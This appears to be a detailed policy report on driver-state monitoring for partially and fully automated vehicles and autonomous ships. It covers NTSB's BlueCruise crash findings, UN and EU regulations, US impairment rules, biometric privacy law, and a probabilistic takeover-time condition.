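Investigators recreated the crash driver's position in another Mach-E and had a test driver hold a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Whether he held it upright or sideways, the system classified every look at the phone as a look through the windscreen. The camera sits on the steering column and faces the driver, so it can't see an object between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. It estimates gaze direction, and the phone was in nearly the same direction as the road.

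The test shows that she could have used a phone without triggering an alert, but it doesn't prove that she did. The NTSB couldn't examine the phone, and her records show no call or text at the time of the crash. The NTSB calls phone use likely, based on the photograph and her failure to react. The system had warned her once for looking away, 26 seconds before impact.

Alcohol is better documented. About three and a half hours after the crash, a hospital test of her blood serum gave 0.126 g/dL. NTSB divided this by 1.2 to convert it to whole blood, which gives 0.105, and then added back what her body would have eliminated at 0.01 to 0.025 g/dL an hour:

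0.105 + 3.5 × 0.01 = 0.14

0.105 + 3.5 × 0.025 = 0.19

Pennsylvania presumes that a driver is impaired at a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08%. BlueCruise could not detect alcohol, and the driver's steady forward gaze resembles that of the drinkers in the Iowa simulator. Prosecutors later charged her with homicide while driving under the influence. The case was still pending, with no trial date, when Newsday reported on it.

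Her speed also left her less time to react. The road's geometry allowed a driver to see the stationary cars for about 5 seconds at 71 mph, compared with 7.9 seconds at the work zone's 45 mph limit. A car that swerved out of her lane just ahead may have shortened her view further. Ford offered a feature that follows posted speed limits, but BlueCruise didn't require drivers to use it. Even with the feature on, she could have set the car to travel at 65 mph, because Ford allowed a margin of up to 20 mph over the limit. The NTSB lists the speed feature's limited integration with BlueCruise among the contributing causes.

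The automation's contribution to this crash is harder to judge. A drunk driver with a phone, travelling 27 mph over the limit at 3 a.m., might have hit the same cars while driving by hand. NTSB attributes her disengagement partly to over-reliance, but it never interviewed her and couldn't establish how well she knew BlueCruise. The case is stronger evidence that the software, which checked her gaze, let her continue hands-free while drunk and far over the speed limit.

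### What the investigators asked for

NTSB asked NHTSA to require better driver monitoring in all new Level 2 cars, and asked Ford to install it in its new vehicles. At a minimum, such systems should:

- warn about short glances that accumulate over a longer period
- distinguish a real look at the road from a look at an object in the same line of sight
- time their alerts to keep the driver's eyes off the road as briefly as possible

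NTSB also asked Ford to require automatic emergency braking whenever BlueCruise is on, since drivers could switch it off, and to reduce how far the system can exceed the speed limit. It recommended that the Department of Transportation issue guidelines for Level 2 design, including maximum speeds based on what the whole system can handle. It repeated a 2022 recommendation that all new vehicles have technology to detect alcohol impairment and then prevent or limit driving.

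The proposals cover attention and alcohol in some detail, but the minimum requirements for monitoring do not include fatigue, perhaps because it was not an established factor in either crash. The recommendations to Ford concern new vehicles, so they would not change the timer in Mach-Es already on the road.

The NTSB wants cars to promote engagement by design, for instance by letting the driver share the steering, which would rely less on catching inattentive drivers. It cites Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024), in which shared control made lane-keeping less precise but improved drivers' engagement. The benefit applies only when drivers keep their hands on the wheel, and neither Ford driver was steering.

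Ford told CNN that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that it would seriously consider the recommendations, according to a report carried by KVIA. Ford's claim about defects is compatible with NTSB's findings, which criticise the design but don't allege that parts broke. A timer that resets after 0.2 seconds was working as Ford intended. According to a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by To Vima, company documents from 2018–19 show that some drivers stopped paying attention or missed warnings while Ford was developing the system. Ford said it had improved the dashboard graphics and the wording of alerts before launch.

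Safety ratings put some pressure on manufacturers in the meantime. In March 2024, IIHS published a test of Level 2 safeguards that examines how accurately a car tracks the driver's head and eyes, whether it detects a phone-shaped object in the driver's hand, and whether a weight on the wheel can defeat the monitoring. But IIHS and Consumer Reports have disagreed about some vehicles. NTSB says both rated BlueCruise favourably compared with its competitors, so a buyer could have chosen the Mach-E partly for its safeguards.

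### Tesla's recall and openpilot

NTSB's earlier Level 2 investigations concerned Teslas that used steering-wheel torque as a measure of driver attention. On one fatal trip in Williston, Florida, Autopilot was engaged for 37 minutes and detected the driver's hands for 25 seconds, or about 1% of the time. In a later crash in Mountain View, California, the driver was playing a game on his phone. NTSB acknowledges that BlueCruise's camera improved on torque sensing, but the way BlueCruise used the camera left different gaps.

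A regulator can also press a manufacturer to change cars that people already own. Tesla carried out its 2023 Autopilot recall through a software update. In April 2024, after crashes in cars that had received the update, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether it had done enough. Weatherbed, in *Tesla’s Autopilot is under investigation again following ‘recall’ software update*, put the number of vehicles covered at over 2 million. The crashes are a reason to investigate, but they don't show that the update failed, since even an effective remedy would leave some crashes. To judge the update, NHTSA would need to compare crashes before and after it for the same amount of driving with Autopilot.

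Driver monitoring also does little when the car detects a hazard too late. A driver who relies on the car's warning in fog can pass every gaze check and still not learn of the danger in time. In March 2026, NHTSA escalated a separate investigation of Tesla's self-driving feature, citing nine crashes in which the software failed to alert drivers quickly in fog and other poor conditions, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday.

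The newest American case involves a windscreen-mounted device that comma.ai sells and owners install themselves. It runs openpilot, the software used in some of the cars in Wang and Zhou's study of takeovers. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that 11 other people were injured. The preliminary investigation opened on 21 September 2026 and covers about 30,000 devices, according to *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), from the Chinese motor-trade outlet 汽车商业评论. The article cautions that a device that was powered on was not necessarily driving the car.

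Comma.ai's devices use a camera to watch the driver for distraction and fatigue. But openpilot is open-source, and owners can install versions modified by other people. The technology outlet IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026) reported that at least one of the fatal crashes may have involved such a version. It appears to be a crash in Louisiana in February 2026, when a Toyota running a variant called FrogPilot hit an empty police car standing in the left lane with its warning lights on. Two passengers in the Toyota's back seat died.

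If regulators set a rule for driver monitoring, they will have to decide whether it applies to the device, the original software or whoever changes the code. Investigators will also need to know which attention rule was running at the time of each crash. The circumstances otherwise resemble the Ford crashes. Comma.ai warns on its website that a stationary vehicle in the same lane may affect openpilot's performance, and it deliberately limits how hard the software can brake, so here too the driver is largely left to deal with the hazard.

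### Does stricter monitoring prevent crashes?

KSAT (2026) reported that, at the hearing on the Ford crashes, the NTSB said hands-free systems are convenient but don't improve safety, because people rely on them too much. This is consistent with crash and insurance records, which show no clear effect from these systems, but it doesn't establish whether Level 2 cars with strict monitoring crash less than those with lax monitoring.

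There is good evidence that reminders bring drivers' eyes back to the road, but much less evidence that this prevents crashes. In the Volvo experiment, hands-on-wheel reminders made no clear difference to how many drivers crashed. Two fatal crashes can show how a rule failed but not how many crashes it prevented, because NTSB does not investigate cases where a driver looked up at the chime and braked.

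American crash reports are a poor basis for a larger comparison. Manufacturers must tell NHTSA about serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was on, but they can report only the crashes they know about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from NTSB. Ford filed 35 reports between July 2021 and December 2025, three of which involved deaths.

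Numbers that small can hide a large benefit. Suppose stricter monitoring would halve the expected number of fatal crashes over the same amount of driving, from 3 to 1.5. If such crashes happen independently, the chance of still seeing three or more is

1 − e^(−1.5) × (1 + 1.5 + 1.5²/2) ≈ 0.19

A change that halved the risk would therefore appear to have had no effect about one time in five. Researchers could get better estimates by pooling data from different manufacturers and including less serious crashes, if they also knew how many miles each system had driven.

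They would also need to separate the effect of monitoring from other improvements in newer cars. A federal standard due to apply to most new vehicles from September 2029 requires automatic emergency braking. NTSB says the standard's tests address the combination of a stationary vehicle, motorway speed and darkness found in both Ford crashes. If fewer Level 2 cars hit stopped vehicles after that, the drop may be due more to better braking than to better attention rules. A fairer test would give otherwise identical cars different alert timings through a software update and compare their crashes and near-crashes. The cars would have to record much more than the 5 seconds of gaze data that survived from the San Antonio crash. The European Union already requires recorders that keep 30 seconds of data on safety systems, and NTSB wants American Level 2 cars to record their driver alerts as well.

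## Which laws already make the driver's state a condition, and what limits do they set on monitoring?

The NTSB can only recommend rules on driver attention, but lawmakers have made some binding. The mildest require just a warning to the driver. Stricter ones require the car to prevent its automation from switching on, or to prompt the driver to take over and then stop if the driver doesn't.

Most of these rules are part of type approval, in which a manufacturer must show an authority that a model complies before selling it. Unlike drink-driving laws, they restrict what the car may do. Many countries base their approvals on regulations negotiated at the United Nations and recognise one another's certificates. The United States does not take part in this arrangement and lets manufacturers certify their own cars against federal standards.

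### Warnings in every new car

Since July 2026, every new car sold in the European Union has needed a distraction warning system. The rule has made direct driver monitoring standard there, as Shu (2026) reports in *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars*. An older rule on drowsiness has covered all new EU cars since July 2024.

| EU warning | Speed | When the car must warn |
|---|---|---|
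| Distraction | 20 to 50 km/h | After the driver has looked away for 6 seconds |
| Distraction | 50 km/h or more | After 3.5 seconds |
| Drowsiness | Above 70 km/h | At level 8 of 9 on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale |

Because the time allowed before a warning drops at 50 km/h, a car at 49 km/h can travel 82 metres before it has to warn a driver who has looked away, but a car at 50 km/h can travel only 49 metres. At 130 km/h the distance is 126 metres.

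Neither system has to do more than warn the driver. Reason, a libertarian American magazine, reports in an article critical of the distraction rule that drivers may switch off the monitoring or its alerts until the car next starts. The car still works fully if the driver ignores every warning, so the driver's state isn't an operating condition here. Requiring only warnings is reasonable for a rule that also covers people driving by hand, given how often current detectors are wrong about drowsiness.

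In 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted international versions of both rules, Regulation 182 on drowsiness and Regulation 183 on distraction. Each passed 35 to 0, according to *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System* and *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems*, two entries on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

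### Level 3: the driver on the same list as the road

United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) goes much further. It covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function that drives the car within its lane at up to 130 km/h, or up to 60 km/h if the car can't change lanes by itself to reach a safe stopping place. The driver has to switch the function on deliberately, and it may start only if all of these conditions hold:

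- the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened
- the driver is available to take over
- the road bars pedestrians and cyclists and has a physical barrier between the two directions
- the weather and the infrastructure permit operation
- the car has passed its self-check and has no relevant fault
- the recorder that logs exchanges of control is working

For Level 3 cars, this regulation already makes part of the operator's state a condition of operation. It lists the driver's availability alongside the type of road, and losing either triggers a takeover request. ISO's standard for writing ODDs, by contrast, keeps the driver's role out of the domain.

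The checks run throughout the drive. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or undoes the belt, the car must issue a takeover request. To count the driver as available, the car must have detected at least two separate signs in the last 30 seconds that the driver could take over, such as blinking, a deliberate movement of the head or body, or the use of a control that only the driver operates. If it hasn't, it gives a distinctive warning. If the warning lasts 15 seconds without a suitable reaction, the car must issue a takeover request.

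During the request, the car keeps driving and switches off any film or game on its own displays. Within 4 seconds, the request must become more insistent and include a vibration or other physical signal. If the driver still hasn't responded, the car begins what the UN calls a minimum risk manoeuvre, braking to a standstill with its hazard lights on. It must wait at least 10 seconds from the start of the request before doing this, except after a severe failure.

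We can use those limits to work out a timeline for a driver who falls asleep at 130 km/h in a car that uses the slowest checks and the shortest request permitted.

| Time since the last signs of availability | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 30 s | Warns the driver |
| 45 s | Issues a takeover request |
| 49 s | Makes the request more insistent |
| 55 s | Starts the minimum risk manoeuvre |
| 64 s | Comes to a stop, if it brakes at 4 m/s² |

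A car that held its speed until the manoeuvre began would carry the sleeping driver a little over 2 kilometres. The car is doing the driving, though, and must be able to stop by itself behind a stationary vehicle at any speed it is allowed to reach. The drivers of the two Fords running BlueCruise had to do that themselves. A manufacturer may also count a driver as unavailable sooner.

The driver has less margin in the 10 seconds before the manoeuvre. When the car meets something unexpected, such as roadworks, it issues the request as soon as it detects the problem. Most of the tired drivers in the German insurers' experiment switched the automation off in under 10 seconds, but some needed longer to check the mirror and the speedometer. A tired driver could therefore meet the deadline without knowing what was around the car. As a partial remedy, the regulation lets a driver end the request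 by taking hold of the wheel only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, based on whether their eyes are on the road or mirrors or their head is turned towards the driving task. This would stop a half-awake driver from taking control by grabbing the wheel, but a gaze check can't establish that the driver has understood the traffic.

For an event known in advance, such as the driver's motorway exit, the rule is more generous. The car has to ask early enough to be standing still before the event even if nobody responds. With v as the speed in metres per second, 10 seconds of waiting and braking at 4 m/s², the minimum distance is

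10v + v² / (2 × 4)

At 130 km/h, or 36.1 m/s, this comes to 361 + 163 = 524 metres. The distance doesn't depend on who is in the driver's seat, because the car is designed to allow for a driver who never responds.

A car that has completed the manoeuvre stays out of automated mode until someone restarts the car. Restarting doesn't make the driver less tired, so this requirement works better as a deterrent than as a test of fitness.

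The availability test is also easy enough that a drowsy or drunk driver could pass it, since both still blink and shift in their seats. The United Nations requires manufacturers to justify their choice of signs to the authority that tests the car, and that authority could insist on something stricter. But the text sets no threshold for fatigue, includes no test for alcohol, and doesn't require that the driver has ever practised a takeover.

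### Level 2: a camera must be watching

Supervised systems come under a separate text, the Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). Its activation list resembles the one for Level 3, but the car doesn't have to confirm that the driver is paying attention before the system starts. The driver has to be in the seat and belted, and the car has to be *able to monitor* whether the driver is disengaged. Someone looking at a phone could therefore switch the system on and would get the first warning a few seconds later.

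The requirement is stricter for manoeuvres than for basic lane keeping, which can start without a positive check that the driver is attentive. The car may not begin a lane change if it has detected that the driver is disengaged, or while it is warning the driver about this. If it temporarily loses track of the driver's gaze, it must stay in its lane.

Above 10 km/h, a driver who looks away and doesn't look back meets four steps. These are the latest times the regulation allows.

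| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 5 s | Ask the driver to look at the road |
| 8 s | Repeat the request more intensely, with sound or vibration |
| 13 s | Instruct the driver to take control at once |
| 18 s | Begin bringing the car to a safe stop |

The Level 2 sequence takes 18 seconds and the slowest Level 3 sequence takes 55. The difference suits the two roles, since a driver supervising at Level 2 may have to act at any moment. But a car at 130 km/h covers 650 metres in 18 seconds, and it may not be able to handle a stationary vehicle in its path.

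The car must prompt the driver to put their hands back on the wheel after 5 seconds without them, or after 10 if it can confirm that the driver is still watching the road. If the driver's hands stay off the wheel, the car must make the prompt more insistent within another 10 seconds.

The 5-second limit matches Ford's timer in the San Antonio crash. The regulation counts a driver as engaged again after looking back at the road for "a sufficient duration", which must be at least 200 milliseconds, and that minimum also matches Ford's timer. A separate clause requires manufacturers to address repeated short glances away, for example by requiring a longer look at the road. Copying Ford's timer alone would not satisfy that clause, but the manufacturer and the approval authority set the numbers. Euro NCAP's count of glances over a 30-second period is more exact, but it affects only a rating.

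The regulation also covers fatigue. If the driver has given no input for a prolonged period, the car needs a way to assess whether the driver is disengaged, such as a drowsiness check. Again there is no threshold. The system must also lock a driver out for the rest of the trip, at the latest, once it has begun a second emergency stop because the driver did not respond.

The regulation's introduction warns that drivers are likely to trust a better system more and supervise it less. It also says that monitoring can detect physical signs of disengagement but can't directly assess mental disengagement. The regulation therefore requires manufacturers to publish free material on what the system can't do and bars them from describing it in misleading terms, but it also says that nobody can guarantee drivers will read or understand the material. The half-hour class in the Volvo experiment did not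 prevent over-trust, so a video on a manufacturer's website seems unlikely to prevent it.

### More automation under the same regulation

The first package of amendments to UN Regulation 171, called the 01 series, allows the car to start manoeuvres itself and to skip hands-on requests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024). A United Nations depositary notice (2025) made the amendments binding from 26 September 2025. Without hands-on requests, the car relies much more on its camera to monitor the driver.

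A second package, the 02 series, went to the World Forum for a vote in June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* reproduces the January debate in GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles. Norway's representative welcomed the improvements to driver monitoring but had reservations about the wider permission for hands-free driving and for manoeuvres the car starts itself, which he said might bring supervised systems too close to automated ones. China's representative asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group replied that each new series added uses and did not set out to correct safety deficiencies. GRVA's chair said the working party would welcome safety data from any delegation.

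China's question was fair, and nobody in the session report answered it with data. Better monitoring could justify hands-free driving if it kept drivers as ready to act as they would be with their hands on the wheel. The Volvo test-track results on hands-on-wheel reminders don't establish whether it can.

Another proposal would let cars withhold hands-on requests at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads, which have no level junctions, rail crossings or marked pedestrian crossings, as GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) summarises it. GRVA sent the proposal to a vote in November 2026. From September 2029, countries could refuse approvals under the preceding version for cars that withhold the requests on such roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs. China objected that the category did not fit its own classification of roads, and Norway asked what the safety benefit was. The precise definition of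 these roads shows how much easier it is to set an operating condition for the road than for the driver's state.

In the best-known test of European policy, EU member states may vote on Tesla's supervised driving system as early as 15 December 2026, according to a *Q&A* (2026) from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group. Tesla has renamed the system from "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" to "Tesla Assisted Driving", which should give buyers a better idea of their role. In the United States, a congressman has asked NHTSA whether Tesla's driver monitoring works, as Popa (2026) reports in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*. The 43 films are good evidence that the monitoring can fail, but they can't show how often it does, because they leave out the drivers it woke.

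### An American gate that does not exist yet

No U.S. federal safety standard sets a minimum performance for driver monitoring. A manufacturer can sell a hands-free car with almost any rule for driver attention it chooses, and NHTSA's main power is to act afterwards if it finds a safety defect, as it did with Autopilot. The NTSB has therefore asked for a minimum requirement, which Europe already has in part.

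Congress has ordered a stricter rule than any in Europe. The Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 calls for all new cars to have technology that monitors driving for signs of impairment, detects a blood alcohol level above the legal limit, or does both. If it detects either, the car must "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation". Reason reports that NHTSA was supposed to write the detailed rule by 2024 and now aims to finish by 2027, after which manufacturers would get time to comply.

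The statute permits a system that keeps the car from starting or one that only limits its speed, so the magazine's term "kill switch" fits only the first. Either system would restrict driving itself, with or without automation, and a person flagged by a faulty sensor could not avoid the restriction by driving by hand. A false alarm would therefore do much more harm than under the UN regulations, where the driver loses a convenience. The lack of a sufficiently accurate detector largely explains the delay.

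American law has long used driving time as a cruder measure of fatigue in lorry drivers. Federal rules generally limit them to 11 hours of driving after 10 consecutive hours off duty. The EU requires a 45-minute break after four and a half hours of driving. These limits don't account for how well a driver slept, but they require no camera, and drivers know in advance when they will have to stop.

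Regulators can also make the driver's state irrelevant by allowing cars without drivers. In July 2026, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, questioned whether driverless cars still need manual controls. The EU's camera rule from the same week covers cars that have a driver, so Popa (2026) overdraws the contrast in *US may scrap the steering-wheel rule for driverless cars* by calling the two approaches opposites. Europe is preparing for driverless cars too. The UN adopted its first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles in June 2026, to take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

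### Duties on the person in the seat

British and German law address the same problem through rules for the driver. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a legal role, the user-in-charge, for someone sitting in position to take the controls while an authorised automated feature drives. This person is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. The immunity does not cover being unfit through drink or drugs while in charge of the vehicle, and it ends if the person has not taken control within the time allowed after a takeover request. The Act leaves much of the detail to later regulations.

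Germany's Road Traffic Act allows the driver of a highly automated car to turn away from the traffic. Section 1b requires the driver to stay *wahrnehmungsbereit*, or ready to perceive, so that they can take over without undue delay when the car signals them to or when conditions obviously no longer suit the automation. This is close to what SAE calls receptivity, but German law makes it a duty that a court can enforce.

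Such duties determine who is to blame and may encourage people to stay fit to drive, but they can't wake a sleeping user-in-charge. That person loses legal protection when the period ends, and by then the car needs a safe way to stop, whatever the law says about its occupant. Duties on drivers and conditions on cars therefore complement each other, because a law can forbid someone to take the seat drunk, which no production car can yet reliably detect, and a car can respond to closed eyes within seconds.

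### What the car may keep

The EU's General Safety Regulation, which requires the two warning systems, also limits how they handle data. They may not continuously record or retain any data beyond what they need to work. The data must stay within a "closed-loop system", may not be made available to third parties and must be deleted immediately after processing. According to the preamble, such systems should work without biometric information, including facial recognition.

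These limits work for a glance timer, which needs only the last few seconds of gaze, but they make other parts of the operator's state much harder to monitor. A car that can't recognise its driver can't compare drooping eyelids with that person's baseline from earlier trips. Skill and trust would be even harder to assess, since the most promising evidence about them is a person's behaviour over weeks.

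Deletion also makes the rules harder to evaluate. The investigators in San Antonio could reconstruct the driver's glances only because the car had kept a record of them. Regulators could partly solve this by having cars count warnings and stops without storing images. European law also allows some recording. The closed-loop rule applies to the two warning systems, but under Regulation 157 a Level 3 driving system can't engage unless the car's recorder works, and Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to monitor how their systems perform in service. The same camera may serve both a warning system that must delete its data and a driving system whose manufacturer must learn from its use, so engineers will have to keep the two data streams separate.

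### Fatigue is not an emotion

People who drive for a living have further protection under Article 5 of the EU's AI Act. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A camera that watches a lorry driver's face might seem to fall under the ban and so need the exception.

The EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition in the workplace does not cover fatigue detection. The Act's preamble excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from the meaning of emotion, and it gives the example of systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. The European Commission kept this interpretation in its February 2025 guidelines. An employer can therefore install a drowsiness detector without relying on the ban's safety exception, although data protection and employment law still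 apply.

If the same camera also reports that a driver is angry or anxious, however, the employer would have to show a medical or safety purpose, because those are emotions. The Commission reads this exception narrowly. It covers protecting life and health but not property, and it does not allow general monitoring of stress or burnout at work. The exception might cover an alert meant to prevent an enraged driver from causing a crash, but it would not cover a monthly chart of drivers' moods for their manager.

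It is unclear whether trust counts as an emotion under the Act. Lee and See treat it as an attitude, and the Act's preamble does not list it among its examples of emotions. A system that inferred over-trust from how late someone takes the wheel would look more like an assessment of behaviour than one that inferred it from a relaxed expression. The workplace ban does not cover private motorists.

### Consent in Illinois

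The United States has no general federal law on biometric privacy, so the limits vary by state. The strictest state law is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. Before a company scans someone's face geometry, it must explain in writing what it is collecting and why, and get the person's written release. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one.

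A gaze tracker may not collect such a scan, because the software can measure the positions of the eyes and head without identifying the driver. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a case about photographs, a federal appeals court held that the Illinois law covers only data capable of identifying a person. Illinois courts do not have to follow that decision, but if they do, a system that discards its measurements will be much safer legally than one that recognises each driver to load a personal baseline.

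Consent is also awkward in a car because the buyer can sign a form at the dealership, but other drivers, such as the buyer's daughter or a mechanic, haven't signed anything. Asking each new driver for a release before the automation engages would solve this, but it would add another screen to click through.

### Surveillance, and what a driver can refuse

Reason objects that the distraction rule turns private cars into surveillance systems by keeping a camera on the driver's face at all times. It acknowledges the closed-loop requirement but points out that it is unclear how authorities will enforce it. It also reports complaints about cost and a worry that constant alerts will themselves distract drivers who are only trying to change the radio station.

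The usual reply is that the camera does not have to identify anyone, the images never need to leave the car, and a driver who isn't looking at the road endangers people who never agreed to the risk. This is persuasive for a system built as the regulation describes, but enforcement is weak because an owner can't see whether the software deletes an image, and a later update could change what it does. Type-approval authorities could reduce the doubt by testing what data leave the vehicle and repeating the test after updates.

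The objection is weaker against a condition on automation than against a rule for all driving. Someone who dislikes the camera can leave hands-free mode off and steer. Drivers have less choice under the EU's distraction rule, because they have to switch the system off again after every start, and they may have none under the American impairment rule. Regulators would therefore find a strict test of the driver's state easiest to defend as a condition of using the automation.

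That argument assumes the driver can refuse, but an employee whose company requires both the automation and the camera cannot. Haulage fleets also already send recordings to outside analysts, so the reply that images never leave the car doesn't apply to their drivers. These employees must be protected by limits on what the employer may do with the results. For example, an employer might be allowed to use a fatigue alert to order a rest but not to cut the driver's pay.

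## How would the operator's state be written into the operating conditions?

Under UN Regulation 157, a Level 3 car gives its driver at least 10 seconds to take over, however alert the driver is. A rule that took account of operator state would compare how long the operator needs to take over in their current state with how long the automation can keep control. Researchers who work on autonomous ships have already written a version of that comparison as an equation.

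### The envelope proposed for ships

*Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope* (Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl, 2021) compared six sets of guidelines for approving autonomous ships. All but one required the applicant to specify the waters where the ship would sail, so moving it to a new route could mean a costly re-approval. An operational design domain (ODD) written in general terms, such as wave height and traffic density, would avoid this. But an ODD leaves out what people have to do, and most autonomous ships will share control with a crew or with operators on shore.

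Rødseth and colleagues expect people to stay involved partly because a large ship is expensive and can do great damage, so it is worth paying someone to supervise it. Ships also move slowly and have room to manoeuvre, which gives an operator time to work out what is happening. Software can model rocks and weather, but it can't reliably predict what the person steering another ship will do.

Their operational envelope has two parts. The first is a space of possible conditions, much like Shakeri's for cars, with dimensions for the surroundings and the ship's technical condition. The second assigns each function, such as navigation or cargo handling, to the automation, a human or both at every point in that space. The assignments for each function must cover the whole space without overlapping, so that it is always clear who or what is responsible for that function.

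In the paper's example, a round trip between the Norwegian ports of Orkanger and Trondheim involves 20 separate operations, which reduce to six general use cases. The automation navigates in normal traffic, and an operator navigates in port and in dense traffic. If all the conditions on a new route fall within those already approved, the owner should in principle only have to prove that they do.

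This envelope includes the operator's job but not the operator's condition. Its internal dimensions describe the ship's engines, sensors and stability, not whether the person responsible for navigation is tired. That person's condition can affect the envelope only through the time they need to respond.

### The deadline and the response time

Rødseth and colleagues define two times for each situation. The maximum response time, T_MR, is the longest the operator needs to reach the controls, understand the situation and be ready to act. The response deadline, T_DL, is the minimum time for which the automation can keep the operation safe without help. A ship runs several functions at once, so its overall deadline is the shortest of theirs. The operator can safely leave the controls when

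T_DL > T_MR

The same two times give four degrees of automation and four of human control.

| Degree | Automation | Human control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Low: T_DL is zero | None: nobody will respond |
| 1 | Partial: copes for a while but can't calculate how long | Available: T_MR is about 20 minutes or more |
| 2 | Constrained: calculates T_DL and alerts the operator in time | Discontinuous: T_MR is about 1 minute or more |
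| 3 | Full: T_DL has no limit | Continuous: T_MR is about zero |

A ship can combine different degrees of automation and human control, and change them during a voyage. In port it might have low automation and continuous human control. On a calm night at sea it might have constrained automation and a crew who are available but asleep. They would need about 20 minutes to wake, get to the bridge and take over.

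The 20 minutes is a rough figure. Fjørtoft and Rødseth, in *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer*, had earlier suggested less than 10 minutes for an operator who might be sleeping. The difference matters a good deal for the radar, because two ships heading straight for each other at 15 knots each cover 10 nautical miles in 20 minutes. The automation would have to recognise the problem at that distance, compared with 5 miles for a 10-minute response. Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023), in *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*, think a 20-minute deadline may be feasible on the open sea in fair weather. *Learning to Swim* describes a project with a similar aim, B0|BZERO, which is meant to let a crewed ship leave its bridge without a watch for eight hours.

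Rødseth and Wennersberg also point out that calling the operator at the edge of the ODD is too late, because the operator then has no time left. The automation has to call while it can still handle the situation, so it should run unattended only in a smaller region inside the ODD, where T_DL exceeds T_MR. They call this region the constrained autonomy domain. Its size depends on the person as well as the machine. With the same ship and radar, it is smaller for a sleeping crew than for one that is awake.

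### What the shipping rules include

Lloyd's Register is a classification society, which means it sets technical standards for ships and inspects them. Its 2017 code was the only one of the six guidelines in the 2021 comparison that did not discuss how humans and automation divide the work, but by 2025 that division had become central to its research. Working with the University of Warwick, Lloyd's Register described an envelope that adds three things to the ODD: how the ship's systems are configured, how the ship moves between states, and which tasks belong to humans or to automation. Including moves between states is useful here because a handover is one of them, and response time matters during a handover.

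The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has put the idea into its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026). The code has applied to cargo ships since 1 July 2026 but is voluntary. IMO plans to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026).

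Under the code, each automated system has its own ODD, and the ship as a whole has an operational envelope, which includes how tasks are divided between humans and systems. If one system leaves its ODD, the ship is in a "degraded state" but may continue operating as long as it stays inside its envelope. If it can't stay inside, it should enter a fallback state planned in advance.

IMO wants the responsible crew and remote operators to "always be able and prepared to take over", and to have "ample time" to understand the situation first. Its code gives no figure for ample time and doesn't include the condition T_DL > T_MR. An authority might reasonably ask whether a sleeping crew counts as prepared. Like ISO's standards for cars, the code covers the operator's fatigue separately from the operator's role. Under its chapter on manning, the number of crew and remote operators should allow for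 fatigue and enough hours of rest.

However, a national authority could bring them together without changing the code. IMO's list of what an envelope should contain ends with any other factors that significantly affect operations. The record that accompanies a remote operations centre's certificate has a space for the centre's limitations, and "human element" is one of the suggested categories. An authority could use that space to set a limit on continuous hours at the controls.

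### From a maximum to a probability

The weak point in T_DL > T_MR is that it requires a maximum response time. Engineers can test a radar and state its minimum range with some confidence, but nobody knows the longest time a given person might take to respond, because response times form a distribution whose slow tail has no obvious end. The extension below therefore replaces the maximum with a probability. It goes beyond what Rødseth and colleagues proposed and is not in IMO's code.

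Let R be the operator's response time, s the operator's current state, and ε (epsilon) the largest share of late responses that the designer or regulator will accept. The condition becomes

P(R > T_DL | s) ≤ ε

In words, the chance that an operator in this state misses the deadline must stay below a set limit.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the deadline is 10 seconds and an alert operator's median response time is 3 seconds. Suppose also that response times are lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. This gives many quick responses and a few very slow ones, roughly the shape that takeover experiments have found. If the standard deviation of the logarithms is 0.5, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, the share of late responses is

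1 − Φ((ln 10 − ln 3) / 0.5) = 1 − Φ(2.41) ≈ 0.8%

If drowsiness doubles the median to 6 seconds, it becomes

1 − Φ((ln 10 − ln 6) / 0.5) = 1 − Φ(1.02) ≈ 15%

The drowsy operator's median response time is twice the alert operator's, but late responses are about 19 times as common. Only the alert operator meets a limit of 1% late responses. Bringing the drowsy operator's share of late responses back to 0.8% would require a deadline of 20 seconds.

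The risk can rise even if the median response time stays the same. If the median remains 3 seconds but the spread grows from 0.5 to 0.6, late responses increase from 0.8% to 2.2%, and comparing typical response times would not reveal the increase. Some operators may also never respond. If one in 100 sleeps through the alarm, no deadline can bring the share of late or missing responses below 1%. Meeting a stricter limit requires detecting the sleeping operator beforehand.

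Whoever applies the condition should measure R up to the point when the operator understands the situation and is ready to act, which can be long after the operator's hands return to the wheel. By that measure, more than a tenth of the moderately tired drivers in the German insurers' experiment would have missed a 10-second deadline.

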